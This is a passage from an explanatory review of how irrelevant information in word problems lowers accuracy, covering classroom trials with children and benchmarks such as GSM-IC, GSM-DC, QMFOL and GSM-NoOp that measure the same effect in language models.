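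The What Works Clearinghouse compared the combination with practice alone among 29 children with difficulties and found no significant differences. The combination group averaged higher on one word-problem test (0.69 against 0.52), while the practice-only group averaged higher on another, which used questions from California's state tests (1.01 against 0.78). This comparison meets the Clearinghouse's standards only with reservations, because the random assignment was compromised. The Clearinghouse's comparison of the verbal steps with practice alone did not meet the standards, because too many children dropped out and the remaining groups were not similar enough at the start.

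Practice may therefore account for much of the gains. But the children who only practised also worked in small groups for ten hours, which the untreated children did not. To show that the irrelevant sentences mattered, the trial would have needed another group that spent those ten hours on problems without them.

Research on lessons suggests that practice could help. In *With task experience students learn to ignore the content*, researchers changed the position of mismatched pictures near the end of a word-learning task to check whether practised students had only learned where not to look. The students had learned to ignore the pictures' content wherever it appeared.

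A mismatched picture is always useless, though, whereas a number in a word problem may be useless in one problem and essential in the next. In the 2015 trial, every problem the children solved alone contained at least one irrelevant sentence, so a child could learn that there is always something to cross out. That rule would be as unreliable on ordinary schoolwork as the rule that every number is needed. The 2014 trial with restated problems was better in this respect because its first lessons contained no irrelevant sentences, but randomly mixing problems with and without them throughout would have been better still.

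### Teaching types of problem

Schema-based instruction, which Asha Jitendra and others have developed, teaches pupils to recognize a few types of problem by their structure, such as problems in which parts make up a whole and problems that compare two quantities. Each type has a diagram with a place for every quantity that belongs to it. In the shorter baker's problem, the whole is the 60 rolls baked and the parts are the 38 sold and the number left, so the diagram has no place for the oven's age.

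Unlike the instruction to cross out unnecessary information, this gives pupils a way to decide what is unnecessary. It works only if they think about what each place in the diagram stands for. A pupil who is just looking for a number to put in an empty box can write 8 in it and subtract as before.

Researchers have tested ways of teaching word problems many times. *Teaching Mathematical Word Problem Solving* (Jitendra, Petersen-Brown and colleagues, 2015) examined the methods of 18 group studies with students who had learning disabilities or were at risk of mathematics difficulties. But a general gain on word problems doesn't show that students learned to ignore extraneous information. They could be choosing the right operation more often, which would help just as much when every number is relevant.

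Swanson's 2015 trial tested diagrams that, like those in schema-based programmes, represented parts of a whole and comparisons. The children who learned only the diagrams practised on problems full of irrelevant sentences, yet on average they scored barely higher than the untrained children. The treatment was brief, and schema-based programmes teach the idea much more thoroughly, so the result is weak evidence about those programmes at their best. But it suggests that a diagram won't help much unless pupils understand why a quantity belongs in it.

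Lynn Fuchs and her colleagues' programmes explicitly teach pupils about irrelevant information. Pupils learn problem types, and then learn that a familiar type can look unfamiliar, for example because the problem includes information they don't need. A child who has learned this may recognize the baker's problem with the oven as the same problem as before. The lesson also contradicts the belief that every number in a problem has a purpose, so it could help pupils whose errors come from expectations about school mathematics. But because these programmes teach several things at once, researchers can't tell from a higher final score how much the lessons on irrelevant information contributed.

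### Has any method been shown to reduce the drop?

<br>

The 2015 trial could not have detected a change in the accuracy drop caused by extraneous information, because the two forms of its story-problem test differed only in names and numbers. The verbal steps raised some children's scores, but perhaps only because the children read the questions more carefully. The large average gains in the meta-analyses by Myers and colleagues and by Vessonen's team have the same limitation, because they measure pupils' improvement on word problems in general.

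Teaching pupils to judge relevance is the most promising approach, because Ng linked this skill to success, and Powell and colleagues showed that children can improve at it. There is no evidence yet that children who improve then lose fewer points to distractors.

A trial could supply that evidence by giving trained and untrained pupils matched problems with and without distractors, before and after the lessons. It would need to be larger than Swanson's 2015 trial, which had between 46 and 56 children in each group, with and without difficulties combined. If the drop in scores with distractors varied between pupils as much as in Hickendorff's data (a standard deviation of about 16 points), the trial would need roughly 110 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved a 12-point drop.

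The untrained pupils should spend equal time on the same problems without the irrelevant sentences. If both groups improved equally on problems without irrelevant sentences, but only the trained group's scores dropped less than before when those sentences were added, the work on irrelevant information would be the likely cause. Researchers should also check whether pupils cross out necessary information, since a pupil who discards too much could do better on problems with distractors and worse on those without them.

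Researchers would also need to repeat the test months later. All the results that the What Works Clearinghouse lists for Swanson's trials come from tests given at the end of the lessons, when the children had just spent weeks looking for sentences to ignore.

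## How much does extraneous information lower language models' scores?

The drop depends mostly on the model. In 2023, one irrelevant sentence lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy on easy school problems from 95% to 72%. In 2026, 20 irrelevant statements in a logic problem lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 1 percentage point and that of the older and smaller Qwen3-32B by 26 points. Distractors that resemble the relevant information tend to lower scores more than others do, and on some tasks even reasoning models' scores still fall by more than 10 points.

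### One irrelevant sentence in 2023

Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on GSM-IC, mainly code-davinci-002. Neither was a reasoning model, so the researchers used the prompt (the text a user enters) to make them write out their work. The table shows code-davinci-002's scores on 100 clean problems and on 4,000 versions of them, each with one distractor.

| What the prompt asked for | Clean | With a distractor | Drop (points) | Solved in every version |
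|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, after one worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 22.6 | 6% |
| Sub-questions, after one worked example | 94.0% | 77.5% | 16.5 | 18% |
| A Python program, after one worked example | 83.0% | 54.4% | 28.6 | 5% |
| Steps, without an example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 | 1% |

Macro accuracy, in the last column, is very low partly because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem. The scores of the second model, text-davinci-003, fell less. Extraneous information lowered them from 80% to 68% when the model wrote out steps and from 81% to 76% when it answered sub-questions.

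These drops probably overstate the harm somewhat, because the researchers chose 100 problems that at least one of the prompting methods had solved. With the same one-example prompt, code-davinci-002 solved about 60% of a broader set of GSM8K problems. So some of its correct answers on the chosen 100 were probably lucky, and even a harmless change of wording might have turned them into errors. Testing reworded versions with no new information would have shown how many errors rewording alone causes.

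The content of the distractor clearly affected scores, and chance in the choice of problems can't explain the difference. When code-davinci-002 wrote out steps, it solved 63% of problems with an on-topic distractor and 81% with an off-topic one. It solved 68% when the distractor mentioned someone connected to a character and 77% when it mentioned a stranger. The size of the number in the distractor mattered least. The model solved 70% of problems when the number was in range and 75% when it was out of range.

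The model could go wrong even without using the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The sentence added to the problem is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. When prompted for sub-questions, the model used the 10 in its calculation and answered $960. When prompted for steps, it left out the 10 but did not account for each bar lasting two months, and answered $96.

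Later experiments with other models found losses of a similar size. Anantheswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, measured an average relative drop of about 26% when they added irrelevant numbers to word problems. A model that solves 80% of the original problems would solve about 59% after a drop of that size.

### Adding distractors in exact numbers

GSM-IC adds only one sentence to each problem, so it can't show whether ten distractors do more harm than one. The GSM-DC benchmark from *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* can, because a program builds every problem from a graph of quantities. Here is one of its problems in plainer English:

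> The arts campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The science park has 1 more Zion market than the arts campus has T&T supermarkets. The arts campus has 4 times as many meat markets as the science park has Zion markets. How many meat markets does the arts campus have?

The science park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion markets, so the arts campus has 4 × 4 = 16 meat markets. GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, which makes the answer 1. This rule, which the prompt explains to the model, is meant to prevent errors caused by large numbers.

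The program can add as many distractors as the designers want. Some stand alone, such as the 4 T&T supermarkets on the engineering campus. Others depend on quantities that the solver needs. For example, the number of seafood supermarkets on the arts campus is the sum of the three quantities in the problem above. A model could calculate this number correctly, but the answer to the problem doesn't depend on it. The program then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

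The researchers tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompt included five worked examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta produced flawless solutions 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

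These falls are not ordinary accuracy drops, because this experiment always included at least one distractor. The scoring is also severe. A solution counts as flawless only if every equation is correct and uses quantities that the model has already defined. The share of correct final answers also fell as distractors increased, but it stayed relatively high. (There are only five possible answers, so a guess is right one time in five.)

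The paper reports that distractors do more harm in longer problems. It describes the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and gives Grok-3-Beta a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. The second value doesn't fit the scores for flawless solutions. With a δ of 0.49, the error rate should rise by a factor of 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, but it rose only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. Distractors may still do more harm in longer problems, but the formula doesn't predict the size of the effect well.

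### Choosing a wrong path or miscalculating

GSM-DC also distinguishes two kinds of error. A model takes a wrong path if it uses an unneeded quantity or leaves out a necessary one. It miscalculates if it takes the right path but gets a value wrong. In one example, GPT-4o-mini chose every quantity correctly but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer under the remainder rule was 4.

The clearest figures come from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model trained on GSM-DC problems without distractors. On problems with up to 15 steps, its solutions were flawless for 82% of the clean versions and 36% of the versions with distractors, a drop of 46 percentage points.

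| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Right path, no errors | 35.9% |
| Right path, but a miscalculation | 5.4% |
| Wrong path | 58.7% |

More than nine in ten failures therefore involved a wrong path. The paper concludes that distractors also disrupt arithmetic, because a model trained with distractors made fewer miscalculations on the right path than one trained on clean problems. But the second model failed on 18% of the problems even without distractors, and many of those failures could have been miscalculations. To show that distractors made its arithmetic worse, the researchers would need to compare its miscalculations on the right path with and without distractors.

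### Newer models on school problems in Bangla

Two benchmarks in Bangla tested more recent models on ordinary school mathematics. For *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) collected about 1,700 problems for grades 6 to 8 from Bangladeshi school materials. They then tested the two models that had done best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, on 60 of the problems with zero to four distractors added. Each distractor contained one number.

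Two distractors lowered the accuracy of both DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 20%. With three or four, DeepSeek's accuracy fell more than Gemini's. The sample of sixty problems was small, and the prompt told the models to give only the answer. Models usually do better on multi-step problems when they write out their work, so the distractors might have lowered accuracy less under a different prompt.

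One of the distractors also shows how hard it is to write a good one. In a problem about two boys with toy cars, the correct answer is that they have 10 and 14. The researchers added that the boys had fewer than 25 cars in total, which is true and unnecessary but looks like a condition that the answer must meet. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its correct answer to 6 and 10. When the researchers also added the price of a car and the hours the boys played, it dismissed both as irrelevant but kept the wrong answer. (A dispute over GSM-NoOp, another benchmark, concerns added statements that seem relevant in this way.)

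Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, built a much larger Bangla test called DistractMath-BN. They took 1,250 problems from two existing benchmarks, MGSM and MSVAMP, and wrote three versions of each problem, each with a different type of distractor. These are the types, with examples for the baker's problem.

| Type of distractor | Example |
|---|---|
| Related entity | The bakery across the street baked 45 rolls. |
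| Orthogonal attribute | Each roll weighs 50 grams. |
| Null-effect event | The baker planned to bake 2 more trays but ran out of flour. |

GPT-4.1 and then a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training checked that the distractors didn't change any answers. After this check, 3,685 problems remained, with an average of 2.7 distractors each. The next table gives the results for MSVAMP, the larger set. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model writes.

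| Model | Clean | With distractors | Drop (points) | Tokens, clean | Tokens, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% | 13.0% | 40.7 | 336 | 710 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.9% | 35.8% | 18.1 | 413 | 662 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 26.9% | 27.8 | 349 | 399 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.7% | 28.8% | 31.9 | 587 | 743 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% | 48.7% | 23.6 | 518 | 612 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | 78.2% | 63.1% | 15.1 | 1,767 | 3,522 |
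| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 81.1% | 66.9% | 14.2 | 1,802 | 3,534 |

The reasoning models had the smallest drops on this set, but they still lost 14 or 15 points, which is a lot for school arithmetic. On MGSM they lost 17.5 and 19.9 points. Over the whole test, they wrote about five times as many tokens as the other models, mostly because they write more even without distractors. Adding distractors slightly less than doubled the length of their traces. The researchers limited these models to 7,168 tokens, so a few of the longest traces may have been cut off before an answer.

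All seven models are small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they worked on problems in a language that many models handle less well than English. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both improved by about 6.5% when Prama and colleagues translated their 60 problems into English. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the largest models do on English problems.

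### The strongest models on logic problems

The best evidence on larger models comes from *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 2,880 logic problems. In each problem, the model reads a set of rules and facts and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or impossible to determine. One rule, for example, is that every student who has passed the comprehensive exam and is enrolled in the capstone course is eligible to graduate.

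The distractors are extra rules that share some of their terms with the needed ones. A program can make one by copying a needed rule and replacing one of its properties. In the example, the new rule might concern students who have passed the exam and play in the orchestra. If nothing in the problem shows that anyone plays in the orchestra, the rule is useless. A language model translates the rules into English and back into logical formulas, and a theorem prover then checks that the answer has not changed.

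Zheng and colleagues tested each model on 576 problems without distractors and on matching problems with 5, 10, 15 or 20. "Reasoning off" means the model answered without first writing a reasoning trace.

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors | Drop from 0 to 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 1.7 |
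| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.4% | 26.4 |

The two best models' scores dropped so little that chance could explain it. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2 errors on the 576 clean problems and 7 on those with 20 distractors, while GPT-5.4's errors rose from 11 to 21. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, whose scores will probably drop no more than this on the same kind of problem.

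Reasoning seems to have made the drop in scores much smaller. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 2.6 points instead of 21.5, and GPT-5.4 lost 1.7 instead of 13.4. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative than comparing different models, which also differ in size and training. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a small drop, because Qwen3-32B also reasoned before answering and had the largest drop of all.

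A small net drop in a model's score can hide both losses and gains on individual problems. For example, GPT-5.4 with high effort got one problem about animals wrong without distractors but right with five. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) likewise warns that overall accuracy under irrelevant context hides changes in individual answers.

Twenty extra rules also lengthen a problem by an average of 603 tokens. To test whether length alone caused the errors, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of the placeholder text "Unimportant Content" to the clean problems and gave them to Qwen3-32B, the model whose accuracy had fallen the most. Its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 76.7% on the clean problems and 50.4% with 20 distractors. Length therefore explains very little of that model's 26-point drop. The control doesn't show which feature of the distractors lowered accuracy, because the placeholder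 text differed from them in nearly every way. It was repetitive, contained no rules and was explicitly labeled as unimportant.

### Distractors that resemble the relevant information

Some models can ignore far more than 20 irrelevant rules if those rules have nothing in common with the ones they need. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight (downloadable) models a chain of four rules: if A holds then B holds, if B holds then C holds, and so on up to E. They told each model that A holds and asked whether E does. They used random strings instead of letters and mixed in up to 128 rules about other strings.

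Five of the models still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules: Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B. Three others, Gemma 4 E2B, Phi-4-mini and a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, fell to 80%. DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with only 64 irrelevant rules, and the researchers stopped testing it there. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage here, since Mistral Small and Gemma 3 27B scored 100% without being reasoning models, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and two of the three models that scored 80% are reasoning models.

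The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, partly because each rests on at most 20 problems. A model with a true success rate of 85% could reach 100% by luck. The correct answer in this part of the test was also always "True". In another part, the rules contradicted each other and the researchers counted "Indeterminate" as correct. Gemma 3 27B scored 0% on that part and Mistral Small scored 0.3%. Models of their type usually answered "True" to those problems too, so these two models' perfect scores with distractors may partly reflect a preference for "True".

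Even so, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points with 20 distractors in QMFOL, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B lost none with 128 in the logic chains. The QMFOL problems are harder in other ways, but their distractors also share terms with the relevant rules. In the logic chains, a model can ignore the distractors and look only for the next rule that contains the string it has just reached.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tests resemblance more directly by varying how similar the distractors are to the target while keeping their number fixed. Across five models, similar distractors lowered accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogies, where the model has to infer a rule from examples. They did not lower accuracy in a task where the names in the question showed which chain of facts to follow. Adding more distractors also lowered accuracy most in analogies, because each one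 gave examples of another possible rule.

The results on school problems fit this pattern. On-topic sentences lowered scores more than off-topic ones in GSM-IC, and the most harmful distractors in DistractMath-BN described related entities, such as another bakery's rolls. Depending on the model, Al Nazi and colleagues found error rates of 46% to 94% with related entities, 24% to 81% with orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% with null-effect events. Another bakery's rolls are in the right unit for a question about the number of rolls, unlike an orthogonal attribute such as a roll's weight.

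### Examinations and long documents

On harder material, reasoning does not always reduce the drop. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test in which 38 models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered the scores of models that reason by default about as much as those of models with no reasoning mode. Average drops ranged from 11.4 to 13.9 points across the types of model.

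The economics results seem to conflict with the QMFOL results, where switching reasoning on nearly eliminated the drop for two models. But the economics test compared different models, so differences in size and training could have hidden a benefit of reasoning. The models that reason by default also started with higher scores, so the same loss in points was a smaller share of their correct answers. The kind of problem may also matter, because a logic problem gives explicit rules for what follows from what, while an economics problem requires judging which facts are relevant.

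In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) report that a single irrelevant clause can still make a model's accuracy collapse on grade-school problems that models otherwise solve well.

In very long documents, the type of irrelevant text seems to matter little. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests models on questions about networks of linked items, which they have to find among large amounts of filler. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 41% and 50% across five types of filler, including essays, computer code and Wikipedia articles. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 72% and 88%, but no two types produced significantly different scores after a correction for the number of comparisons.

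The amount of text had no significant effect either. As it grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, a difference that a larger test might well confirm. Even the shortest text was hundreds of pages long, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filler lowered scores compared with no filler.

Irrelevant documents can lower a model's score considerably when the prompt suggests that they contain the answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes a test of factual questions in which the prompt began with four example questions, each with documents that contained the answer, and ended with a question whose documents did not. The model scored 30 to 40% lower, in relative terms, than it did on the same questions without any documents. The four examples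 may have lowered the score further by suggesting that the answer would always be in the documents.

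## Do models fail to reason, or do they take the added statement as meant?

A model that subtracts the burnt rolls in the baker's problem may have done so because it saw the word "burnt", without considering the question. Or it may have assumed, as a person might, that nobody would mention burnt rolls unless they mattered. Researchers have debated these explanations mainly using one benchmark, GSM-NoOp. Much of the drop in accuracy on this benchmark probably comes from added statements whose relevance is debatable, but models also make errors that no sensible reading of the problem explains.

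### The kiwi problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that seems relevant but requires no operation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of those are slightly smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

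The five small kiwis still count toward the total, so the expected answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted them and answered 185.

The table compares scores on the templates without an addition, with two more clauses that the solver needs, and with one irrelevant statement.

| Model | Original templates | Two more necessary clauses | One irrelevant statement | Drop from the irrelevant statement (points) |
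|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, is Phi-3-mini's fall from its score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. The templates without the added statement are a fairer baseline, and the drop from that baseline is 62.7 points.

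Adding one irrelevant statement hurt all six models' scores more than adding two necessary clauses did, so the extra length and complexity can't explain the drop. The contrast is clearest for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which did at least as well with the necessary clauses as without them but scored 15 points lower with the irrelevant statement.

### Why Mirzadeh and colleagues blamed pattern matching

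The original prompts each included eight worked examples from GSM8K, which Mirzadeh and colleagues tried replacing in two ways. In one version, all eight examples were variants of the problem the model had to solve, with different numbers and no irrelevant statement, so the model only had to repeat the same steps. In the other, the examples came from different GSM-NoOp problems, and their solutions did not use the added statements.

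Neither change restored the lost accuracy in the main comparison. With the GSM-NoOp examples, Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. However, some models that were weaker on ordinary problems did much better after seeing eight variants of the same problem. The researchers noted this improvement but did not explain it.

GSM-Symbolic concludes that the models match a problem to similar ones from their training and copy the steps instead of reasoning about it. If that is right, a model subtracts the small kiwis because similar wording in its training data usually called for subtraction. The paper also reports that models often treated a "discount" as a multiplication, whatever the context.

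The paper presents this as a hypothesis, but its co-author Mehrdad Farajtabar was more definite in public. According to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*, he said the team had found "no evidence of formal reasoning" in language models. He expected larger models to become better pattern matchers but not necessarily better reasoners. The AI researcher François Chollet said the study added to the evidence for a view that had been heretical in early 2023 and was becoming conventional wisdom.

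The experiment with GSM-NoOp examples is the strongest evidence that models fail to reason. A person shown eight solutions that ignore an added statement would probably realize that the questioner wants such statements ignored. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 failed to do so, but they are small models, so their failure is weak evidence about larger ones.

### The conversational reading

*The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post, raised an objection within days. Its title refers to the philosopher Grice, whose maxim of relevance may also explain why pupils use surplus numbers. The blogger imagines a friend asking the kiwi question in a pub, and would assume that the size of the five kiwis mattered, perhaps because a kiwi has to be a certain size to count. The blogger argues that people learn to suspect a trick only through years of school tests.

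The blogger then told ChatGPT that the question came from an intelligence test and that such tests may include irrelevant information meant to mislead. ChatGPT answered 190. This was a single trial, and the instruction nearly gave away the trick. A reporter also got the right answer from o1-preview, according to BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason*. The model solved 77% of these problems in the original study, so its correct answer here isn't surprising.

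Boguraev and colleagues base the more general argument on their view of mathematics as communication, which they call the "Communicative Math Hypothesis". For example, 3x + 9 and 3(x + 3) are equal, but a reader can learn something from which one the writer chose. A model trained on human mathematics should learn these signals too, and some of what looks like fragility may be sensitivity to them.

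Two experiments tested this idea. In the first, GPT-4o received pairs of equivalent equations written in opposite orders, wrote a word problem for each equation, and then had to recover the equation from the word problem. Over five sets of 200 pairs, it recovered the equation in its original order 52% of the time and in the reverse order only 0.2% of the time. The word problems had preserved information about the order, although the order makes no logical difference.

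The second experiment used ten mathematical rules and proofs from a study of expert mathematicians. The researchers arranged the expressions in each one in every possible order and measured how improbable each order was under four small language models. The models clearly favored the natural order in nine of the ten. The exception was the product rule written with f and g, a notation the mathematicians had also found odd. When the researchers wrote f(x) and g(x) instead, the models favored the natural order there too. The general pattern also held when they reworded the proofs and replaced the variable names with emojis, so the models were not just recalling familiar text.

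The experiments make the conversational reading more plausible, but neither included a distractor, so they did not test it on problems like those in GSM-NoOp. The paper mentions extraneous information only briefly.

They also don't rule out pattern matching. A model could prefer the natural order of a proof because it has learned abstract patterns from many other proofs. It could likewise have learned that people who mention a defect usually want the defective items left out. Subtracting the small kiwis would then be both pattern matching and a guess at the questioner's intention. The important question is whether the model applies the pattern only where it makes sense.

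### A replication with a relevance audit

A March 2026 replication examined this question. Apple had never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the replicators made their own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one distractor for each of 1,000 problems, guided by three examples from the original paper, and 945 of the results were usable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited the statements, labelling each as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) truly irrelevant. These are some of its labels.

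| Added statement | Decision |
|---|---|
| A shop takes 15% off orders of at least 50 anchors, but the order is smaller | Kept |
| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February, but the question is about a later total | Kept |
| 4 of the boys have sisters among the girls | Kept |
| A review found that 3 of Qasim's baskets were worth 2 points, not 3 | Removed |
| The items were on sale for €12 last month | Removed |
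| The same bags held 8 kg last season | Removed |

The replicators tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of distractors, the drops were close to those in the original study. On the 117 audited problems, they were between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none differed significantly from zero.

The replicators tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published their paper, and it also lost almost nothing on the audited problems. Progress since 2024 can't explain that result, so the choice of distractors must account for much of GPT-4o's original 32-point drop. The replicators still described the 2024 findings as valid for the models of the time. Their own result makes that doubtful for GPT-4o, though they didn't retest Phi-3-mini or the other small models, which had the largest drops.

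The result has two weaknesses: a language model wrote the distractors, which may differ from Apple's, and the sample is small. If a model solves about 95% of 117 problems, the margin of error on its score is about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, or more if several problems come from the same template. The audited distractors could still have a modest effect, though not one of 32 points.

Claude Opus also audited the statements and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two auditors' kappa was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If that figure describes the choice between keeping and removing a statement, I calculate roughly that Opus kept nearly nine in ten of the statements GPT-5.5 kept, so the disagreement would be mostly about how strict to be. The drops remained statistically indistinguishable from zero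 with Opus's larger selection, which makes the result more convincing.

A more serious problem is that the audit may have kept the easiest items. GPT-5.5 may label a statement ambiguous whenever it tends to use that statement in its own solution. If other models tend to use the same statements, the audit would remove the ones that mislead models, whether or not a careful person would find them ambiguous.

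The removed examples give some reason to worry about this. Last month's sale price shouldn't affect what somebody pays today, just as Luis's days off in February shouldn't affect a later total. Yet GPT-5.5 removed the sale price and kept the days off. Its reason was that a problem with two prices doesn't make clear which one to use, but the words "last month" seem to make that clear. To find out how many of the removed statements are ambiguous, researchers would have to give them to people who don't know how the models answered.

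### A rebuilt test that still produced large drops

Qu and Gomes also rebuilt GSM-NoOp, but chose the statements differently. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three statements for each template, and the researchers picked one by hand. The chosen statement had to leave the calculation unchanged and be plausible enough to distract a solver. They then checked a random sample of the finished problems.

Llama 3.3 70B's score still fell from 95.0% to 78.0% when it wrote out its steps. Qu and Gomes also tested neutral statements, some of which reused the distractor's number only descriptively while others had no digits. The table shows the drops in percentage points.

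| Added statement | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible distractor | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| Neutral, with the same number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Neutral, without digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

So most of the harm came from what the statement suggested, not from its length or the number in it. Both explanations predict this, because a statement that suggests a subtraction could trigger a learned pattern or make the subtraction seem intended.

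These results contradict the replication less directly than they seem to. The audit selected statements that were clearly irrelevant, whereas Qu and Gomes avoided any that were too easy to ignore, so some of theirs may be as debatable as the small kiwis. The two studies also tested different models, and Llama 3.3 70B may be easier to distract than GPT-4o.

### Both explanations applied to three problems

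The bulk discount and Luis's days off can distinguish between the two explanations, unlike the kiwi problem. "Simple pattern matching" here means turning a word such as "discount" into an operation regardless of context.

| Problem | Simple pattern matching | Conversational reading |
|---|---|---|
| Five kiwis are small | Subtract 5 | Subtract 5, if small kiwis seem not to count |
| 15% off orders of at least 50 anchors | Take off 15% | Charge the full price, since the order is too small |
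| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February | Subtract 3 days | Ignore them, since the question is about a later total |

In the kiwi problem, the word "but" makes the conversational reading more natural, because it suggests that the small kiwis are an exception to the count. However, this reading also requires assuming that Oliver threw them away or that the questioner wants only normal ones, which is less natural than assuming that a baker threw away burnt rolls. Researchers could test whether models read the problem this way by asking how many kiwis Oliver has "including the small ones". A model that subtracted the five only because it took the question to exclude them should now answer 190, so the conversational reading would not explain an answer of 185.

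The wording of the discount and the days off should mislead a solver who works from keywords. A reader might wonder why the discount is mentioned, but according to the problem, it doesn't apply. The three models lost almost no accuracy on the audited problems overall, which counts against the idea that they are simply matching patterns.

If a model reliably checks whether a condition holds and which month the question is about, it is doing much of what we ordinarily call reasoning, at least on school problems, even if we describe those checks as more sophisticated patterns. To remain a useful alternative, the pattern-matching account has to predict which problems such a model will get wrong.

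### Which errors can the conversational reading excuse?

The conversational reading is most convincing for problems where the added statement may change the answer. If a review finds that three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points instead of three, his total should probably be three points lower. A model that lowers the total has followed the text, and a test that marks the lower total as an error is wrong.

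Another GSM-NoOp problem is harder to judge. Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $90 − $30 = $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-mini and o1-preview compared only the food that was left and answered $39. The error is understandable, since the donation is part of the question itself and a cooperative reader would look for a way to make it matter. But $39 is the difference in cost for only the food kept, and the question is about all the food bought.

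The answer o1-preview gave about Liam's school supplies is much harder to excuse. Liam buys 24 erasers, 10 notebooks and some paper, which cost $291 at today's prices. The problem asks what he should pay now, and adds that because of inflation, prices were 10% lower last year. The model calculated last year's prices and answered $261.90. A reader may well expect the remark about inflation to matter, but not so much that they would charge Liam last year's prices for things he buys now.

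The conversational reading also does not easily explain why neutral statements lowered performance in Qu and Gomes's experiment. Adding the number in a descriptive sentence lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by 7.6 points, while a similar sentence without digits made almost no difference. These sentences were meant to suggest no calculation, so it is hard to see what intention the model could have been following.

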